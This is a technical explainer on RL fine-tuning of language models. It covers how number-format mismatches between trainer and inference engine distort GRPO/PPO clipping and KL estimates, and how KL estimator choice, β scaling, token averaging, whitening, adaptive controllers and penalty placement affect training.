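Most training code uses 16-bit numbers for speed. BF16, the usual format, covers a very wide range but has only 7 fraction bits, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 has 10 fraction bits, so the next number after 1 is 1.00098, but it can't represent anything above about 65,000. FP32 has 23 fraction bits but needs twice the memory.

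Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, traced a training failure to these formats. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO on a simple task, using vLLM to generate the rollouts. The reward was minus the length of the response, so the best policy emits EOS immediately.

| Stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | vLLM | Learning rate | Converged |
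|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |

In the failing FP32 run, they scored each batch in both formats with the same weights. The log-probabilities of the sampled tokens differed by 0.076 on average, and by as much as 3.05 for a single token. The FP32 values were lower by 0.0105 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149. Rare tokens had the largest errors, because the error in a token's log-probability is the error in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average logit error over the vocabulary. A very likely token dominates that average, so its error mostly cancels, while a rare token's does not.

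Dirhoussi and colleagues call the lower FP32 values a systematic bias. The sampler identity implies a drop of about this size. vLLM sampled the tokens from the BF16 distribution, so they should be less likely on average under any other distribution. When the log-probability gaps are small and roughly normal, the expected drop is half their variance, or 0.011.

The harm came from PPO's clipping, which GRPO shares, and not from a KL penalty, since the loss in this experiment had none. Clipping excludes a token from the update once its probability has moved more than 20% in the favored direction. With a log-probability gap of 0.25, a token appears to have moved 28% before the policy has changed at all. At the third step, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% when the formats matched. When Dirhoussi and colleagues raised the clipping limit high enough that it never applied, training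 converged despite the precision gap. It also converged when they computed PPO's ratio from BF16 log-probabilities and kept the rest in FP32.

The failure in the last row of the table has a different cause. Steps of 10⁻⁶ are too small to change most BF16 weights, so they are lost to rounding. kdubovikov (2026), in *fix(async-grpo): honor model init dtype*, pointed out that the same trainer always loaded models in FP32, even when the user had configured a 16-bit format. The proposed change would allow BF16 weights, which save memory, but at a low learning rate this rounding could stop training.

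### What such a gap would do to the KL penalty

This experiment did not compare a policy with a reference model, so the following is an extrapolation. Suppose the code samples rollouts in BF16, then scores the policy in FP32 and the reference model in BF16, and the per-token gap in log-probability has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Over a 1,000-token response, even if the two models had identical weights, k1 would add up to about −10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), give or take 5, and k3 to about +11, since k3 is roughly half the squared gap when the gap is small.

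Hugging Face's FAQ recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10, so this error would be as large as the whole recommended range. At β = 0.05, it changes the reward by only about half a point. The change is nearly the same for every response of equal length, so it mainly creates an incentive to write longer responses under k1 or shorter ones under k3. Single tokens could matter more. At the largest measured gap, 3.05, k3 is 17 if the policy's log-probability is lower and 2 if it is higher.

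The estimate assumes normally distributed gaps and uses numbers from one small model. The gap also grew during training. At the first step its standard deviation was 0.043, which would give −0.6 under k1 and +0.9 under k3. A check at the start of training could miss a gap of that size if its tolerance is loose.

The check can be stricter when the same software computes both passes. Two BF16 passes in the same trainer agreed exactly in all 100 steps of Dirhoussi's matched run. Across different engines, *Common Pitfalls*, a guide for verl-omni, which trains image generators and other models, accepts a KL difference of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the first step. That figure compares the policy with its previous version rather than with the reference model, but the numerical cause is the same.

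### Is matching BF16 enough?

Even when both use BF16, training and inference engines order their calculations differently and so round differently. The errors accumulate over a long response. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the mismatch in the probability of a whole response was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. This conflicts with the view of Dirhoussi and colleagues that the remaining difference between a BF16 trainer and BF16 vLLM is negligible.

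They then trained this model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should get close to 100% accuracy. With BF16 for both training and inference, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in another before it collapsed. FP16 reached 99%. FP16 also did better with a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

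The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ. The exact zero in Dirhoussi's matched run comes from comparing two passes inside the trainer, without vLLM. That run also lasted only 100 steps, on a task where responses should shrink to one token. Qi and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens of context and trained for much longer, so their evidence is more relevant to long reasoning runs. However, it concerns PPO-style updates, so it doesn't directly measure how FP16 affects the KL penalty.

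### Fixes for the precision gap

For the KL penalty alone, the code should score the policy and the reference model in the same engine and number format, even if vLLM has already returned log-probabilities for the policy. This requires an extra forward pass through the policy. It also rules out compressing the reference model to save memory, which would reduce the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes in 16 bits to 3.5 gigabytes in 4 bits.

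Dirhoussi and colleagues prefer FP16 for both training and inference where the hardware and software support it. FP16 has a narrow range, so the trainer has to multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, then divide the gradients by the same factor. Common frameworks do this automatically, but Qi and colleagues expect that overflow could still cause problems in extremely large models. BF16 arithmetic with weights stored in FP32 is a more widely supported option. TRL's PPO trainer uses BF16 arithmetic by default.

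Running inference in FP32 also stabilized training in Qi's tests, but generation took nearly three times as long. Correcting the updates with importance weights adds about 25% to the training computation, and the final model is still tuned to the trainer's probabilities rather than the ones users get. Turning off PPO's clipping needs no extra computation and made training succeed on the toy task, but it removes the protection against large updates and leaves the gap in every log-ratio that the KL penalty uses.

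## The size of the penalty relative to the reward, and where it is applied

Even a correct KL estimate can enter training at the wrong strength, or in a place where it has little effect.

### Reward per nat

Because β is measured in reward per nat of KL, doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) gives the policy that maximizes the objective, in which each response has a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Reward and β appear only as a ratio, so a β copied from another project is of little use unless you also know that project's reward scale.

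Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 for all three model sizes in their summarization runs, although the standard deviation of the reward model's scores was 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.36 for 2.8 billion and 1.91 for 6.9 billion. One standard deviation of reward therefore offset the penalty on 33, 27 and 38 nats of drift, respectively, which made the same β about 40% stricter for the middle model than for the largest. In the two 1-billion runs that ended in garbled summaries, the penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points were only 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations of reward.

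The spread of reward scores depends on how the reward model was trained. Its loss uses only the difference between two responses' scores, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model that predicts preferences more confidently produces more widely spread scores, so the KL penalty needs a larger β to restrain the policy equally.

Developers tend to choose β by its results. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing β ad hoc, usually 0.02, to keep the KL in a reasonable-looking range. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, human ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

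### Sum or mean over tokens

The objective uses the KL of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. If the code subtracts β times the mean per-token KL instead, it divides the penalty by the response length. With β = 0.05 and a 500-token response, the penalty per nat falls from 0.05 to 0.0001.

Averaging also lets a policy dilute the penalty. If a response has 50 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 1, the mean is 1. Adding 450 tokens on which the two models agree lowers the mean to 0.1 but leaves the sum at 50.

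The meaning of a KL target also depends on whether the code sums KL over the response or averages it over tokens. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats over a 24-token response, or 0.25 per token. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, sets its target at 0.15 per token, which allows 150 nats over 1,000 tokens. If someone copied the target of 6 into code that logs the per-token mean, it would allow 6,000 nats over the same length.

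GRPO's loss also averages over tokens, but this does not change the trade-off between reward and KL penalty within a response. Each token's loss includes the full advantage of the response (how far its reward exceeds the average for that prompt) and the token's own KL term, so dividing by the number of tokens shrinks both equally.

### Normalized and whitened rewards

One way to make β portable is to fix the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues found that the code multiplies each score by 1/σ and then subtracts μ/σ, where μ and σ are the measured mean and standard deviation. β is then measured in standard deviations of reward per nat of KL.

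OpenAI's later summarization project, led by Stiennon, only shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and the N+ paper did the same. A shift adds the same amount to every response's score, so it doesn't change the size of the KL penalty relative to differences in reward. It matters only when some scores are fixed, such as the −1 for a response without an EOS token. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for Reddit summaries, with rewards scaled to unit variance. The N+ paper used β = 0.05. Dividing that by 1.66, the spread of its 1-billion-parameter model's scores, gives 0.030, so the two penalties are about equally strict. The comparison is rough because the two projects measured the spread on different text.

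Whitening happens later, during PPO. The 2019 code rescales the per-token rewards in each minibatch without shifting their mean:

R′ = (R − μ) / √(s² + 10⁻⁸) + μ

Here R is the reward for one token, including its KL penalty, and μ and s² are the mean and variance of R over the minibatch. Dividing by s scales the score and the penalty equally, so their ratio doesn't change. However, the formula also adds a constant, μ(1 − 1/s), to every token.

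Suppose all summaries are 40 tokens long and score 3, with negligible KL. Then μ is 0.075, s is 0.47, and the constant is −0.085. In the original units, each token costs 0.04 points, as much as 0.8 nats of drift at β = 0.05. A summary ten tokens shorter saves 0.4 points. (If the average reward is negative, as it can be early in training, the charge becomes a bonus for length.)

This may explain part of the difference Huang and colleagues saw between runs with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and the judge preferred them less often. At equal lengths, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower preference seems to come from this judge's tendency to favor longer summaries.

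### The hidden factor in GRPO

GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. The KL term sits in the loss, outside this division. Per response, the quantity to maximize is

(r − mean)/σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · [(r − mean) − βσ · KL]

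The coefficient is therefore βσ in units of the original reward. This makes β independent of the overall reward scale, but the penalty on drift now varies from prompt to prompt. With a learned reward model and β = 0.05, a group with σ = 2 has a coefficient of 0.1. A group with nearly identical responses and σ = 0.1 has a coefficient of 0.005, so the policy can drift twenty times as far per point of reward, even though the score differences in that group may be noise.

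For a reward of 0 or 1, σ is at most about 0.5, which it reaches when half the responses are correct. If all are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and only the KL term pulls on the policy, back toward the reference model.

TRL can switch this scaling off or compute one σ for the whole batch. With a 0-or-1 reward, switching it off at the same β makes the penalty at least about twice as strong relative to the reward, so β needs retuning. With a batch-wide σ, the penalty's strength relative to the reward is the same for all prompts in a batch, but it still changes as training proceeds.

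### Adaptive β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises by up to 2% per update when the KL is too high and falls by up to 2% when it is too low. Every run starts at a KL of zero, so β falls at first and recovers once the policy has drifted far enough.

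A persistently negative estimate prevents the recovery. The error stays clipped at −0.2, so β shrinks by 2% per update and falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 updates. Those 100 updates are only about 5% of a run with their two million responses in batches of 1,024. Clipping also hides the fault, because a KL of −50 changes β by the same percentage as any other value below 80% of the target. The bonus from the negative estimate shrinks along with β, so the run ends with almost no penalty.

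Other controllers can fail faster. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same formula with 0.2 in place of 0.1, which would cut β to 1.7% of its starting value after 100 updates. *Pixelis* adds a term for accumulated past errors. With its default settings and an estimate stuck at −0.05 per token, after about 25 updates β would be falling by 31% per update, down to a floor of 0.001.

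OpenAI's code computes the factor 0.1 as the number of steps, which is the batch size, divided by a "horizon" of 10,000. A batch of 1,024 responses gives 0.102, close to the paper's value. With a batch of 64 and the same horizon, the controller changes β by at most 0.13% per update.

A fixed β avoids these problems, and Lambert reports that practice has largely returned to using one. TRL has deleted its adaptive controller. A controller is still useful when nobody can know the reward scale in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes its reward from how far training moved another model, on a scale that can't be determined from that model's weights. Its controller responds to the sign of that reward rather than to a KL target. A controller that uses a KL target should have a minimum β and stop adjusting when the KL estimate is negative.

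### In the reward or in the loss

PPO code traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. GRPO popularized putting the estimate in the loss and differentiating it. The two placements have different effects, even with the same formula and β.

Changing the policy changes the average KL estimate by changing both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. In general, the correct gradient must include both effects. When the estimate is in the loss, the gradient includes only the first, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through sampling. When the estimate is in the reward, the gradient includes only the second, because reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number.

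For k1, the change in value averages to zero. Differentiating k1 gives the gradient of log π(token), and since probabilities add up to 1, increases for some tokens cancel decreases for others. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole correct gradient, while putting it in the loss gives only noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives this result and the corresponding ones for k2 and k3 in the loss.

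The two-token example shows the differences. Each entry is the average push on the logit of token A, and a positive push makes A more likely.

| | Policy gives A 0.7, reference 0.9 | Policy gives A 0.9, reference 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | +0.283 | −0.121 |
| k1 in the reward | +0.283 | −0.121 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | +0.283 | −0.121 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.083 | +0.079 |
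| k3 in the loss | +0.200 | −0.200 |

k3 in the reward pushes the wrong way when the policy is sharper than the reference model. In the right-hand column, the policy has nearly abandoned token B, and k3 is 0.90 for B but only 0.03 for A. As a deduction from the reward, it punishes B, so PPO makes B rarer still, and k3 for B grows further.

k3 in the loss always pushes toward the reference model here, but with the wrong force. Tang and Munos show that for a single draw its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped. This divergence averages over the reference model's text. It penalizes a policy for giving up what the reference model would write, and hardly at all for writing something the reference model never would. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", while many other papers call it "forward".)

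This difference can matter a great deal in RLHF. Suppose a garbage response has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model and scores 1 point more than everything else. With β = 0.05 and the intended KL, the best policy gives it a probability of 0.05%. With the swapped KL, Tang and Munos's formula for the best policy gives it 95%, and making the response rarer under the reference model would barely change that. A real policy might never find such a response, but if it did, the penalty would do little to stop the policy from favoring it.

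k2 has the correct gradient in the loss despite being a biased estimate of the KL. In a multi-token response, however, no token-by-token loss accounts for the effect of a token on the KL of later ones. k1 in the reward does, because PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow.

The start-of-training check can't reveal a wrong placement, since every KL value in these setups is correct.

### Experiments on placement

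Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems from the MATH dataset. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward for a given KL. This is expected, because the two divergences nearly coincide close to the reference model. They then used the KL alone to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from the target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

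In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four combinations on the same dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, rewarding correct final answers.

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, best results | Often unstable |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable, weaker results |

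Training with k1 in the loss was unstable in some runs but not others. Llama was stable only at 0.1. For Qwen at 0.1, the paper describes the run as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption. This inconsistent pattern is what we would expect if the term adds only noise. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to its high bias and variance. The push in the wrong direction in the example above is one form this bias can take.

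For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6.21% on math tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was larger on math (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). These results support using k1 in the reward, but they don't show that it generally helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

Shah and colleagues compared runs at equal β, but the same β does not restrain the policy equally in the two setups, and a larger β lowered performance in both. Some of the gain may therefore come from a weaker penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal KL, and found little difference.

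For k1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues list these settings:

- **verl:** `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`
- **OpenRLHF:** `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset
- **SkyRL:** `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"`

Option names change between versions, so it is worth confirming them in the installed code.

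TRL's GRPO trainer puts k3 in the loss. Its use_bias_correction_kl option, which is off by default, multiplies the KL term by the ratio of the policy's current probability for the token to its probability at sampling time. If the gradient also flows through this ratio, it includes the missing part, and the table's +0.083 and +0.200 add up to the correct +0.283. This gradient still omits the effect on later tokens.

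### Training without the penalty

Many recent recipes avoid these choices by setting β to 0, which is also the default in TRL's GRPO trainer. With β at 0, the trainer doesn't load a reference model, which saves memory and time. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published methods, gives β = 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and 0 for DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and Lite PPO.

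Lambert describes the same trend in models that use tools over many turns. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his coauthors found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. They think the main danger in such long runs is a gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the text, which newer methods limit directly.

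Shah and colleagues found a stronger case for the penalty in asynchronous training, where the rollouts come from a policy several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with β = 0.005 and rollouts up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They note that regularly resetting the reference model to the current policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. When they trained the same model on code problems without stale rollouts, the run with no penalty did best. These results are compatible with those from TMax. The penalty can stabilize training on stale rollouts, though it reduces reward somewhat.

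Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Strange text does not make a wrong answer correct, so the penalty has less to prevent. A learned reward model, however, can give strange text a high score. InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0 came from training with learned reward models, as did the garbled summaries that Huang and colleagues got even at β = 0.05.

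The case for β = 0 therefore doesn't carry over to RLHF with a learned reward model. Someone who moves such a project from TRL's PPO trainer to its GRPO trainer and keeps the defaults loses the KL penalty. They also won't see the resulting drift in the logs, because the GRPO trainer logs the KL only when β is not zero.
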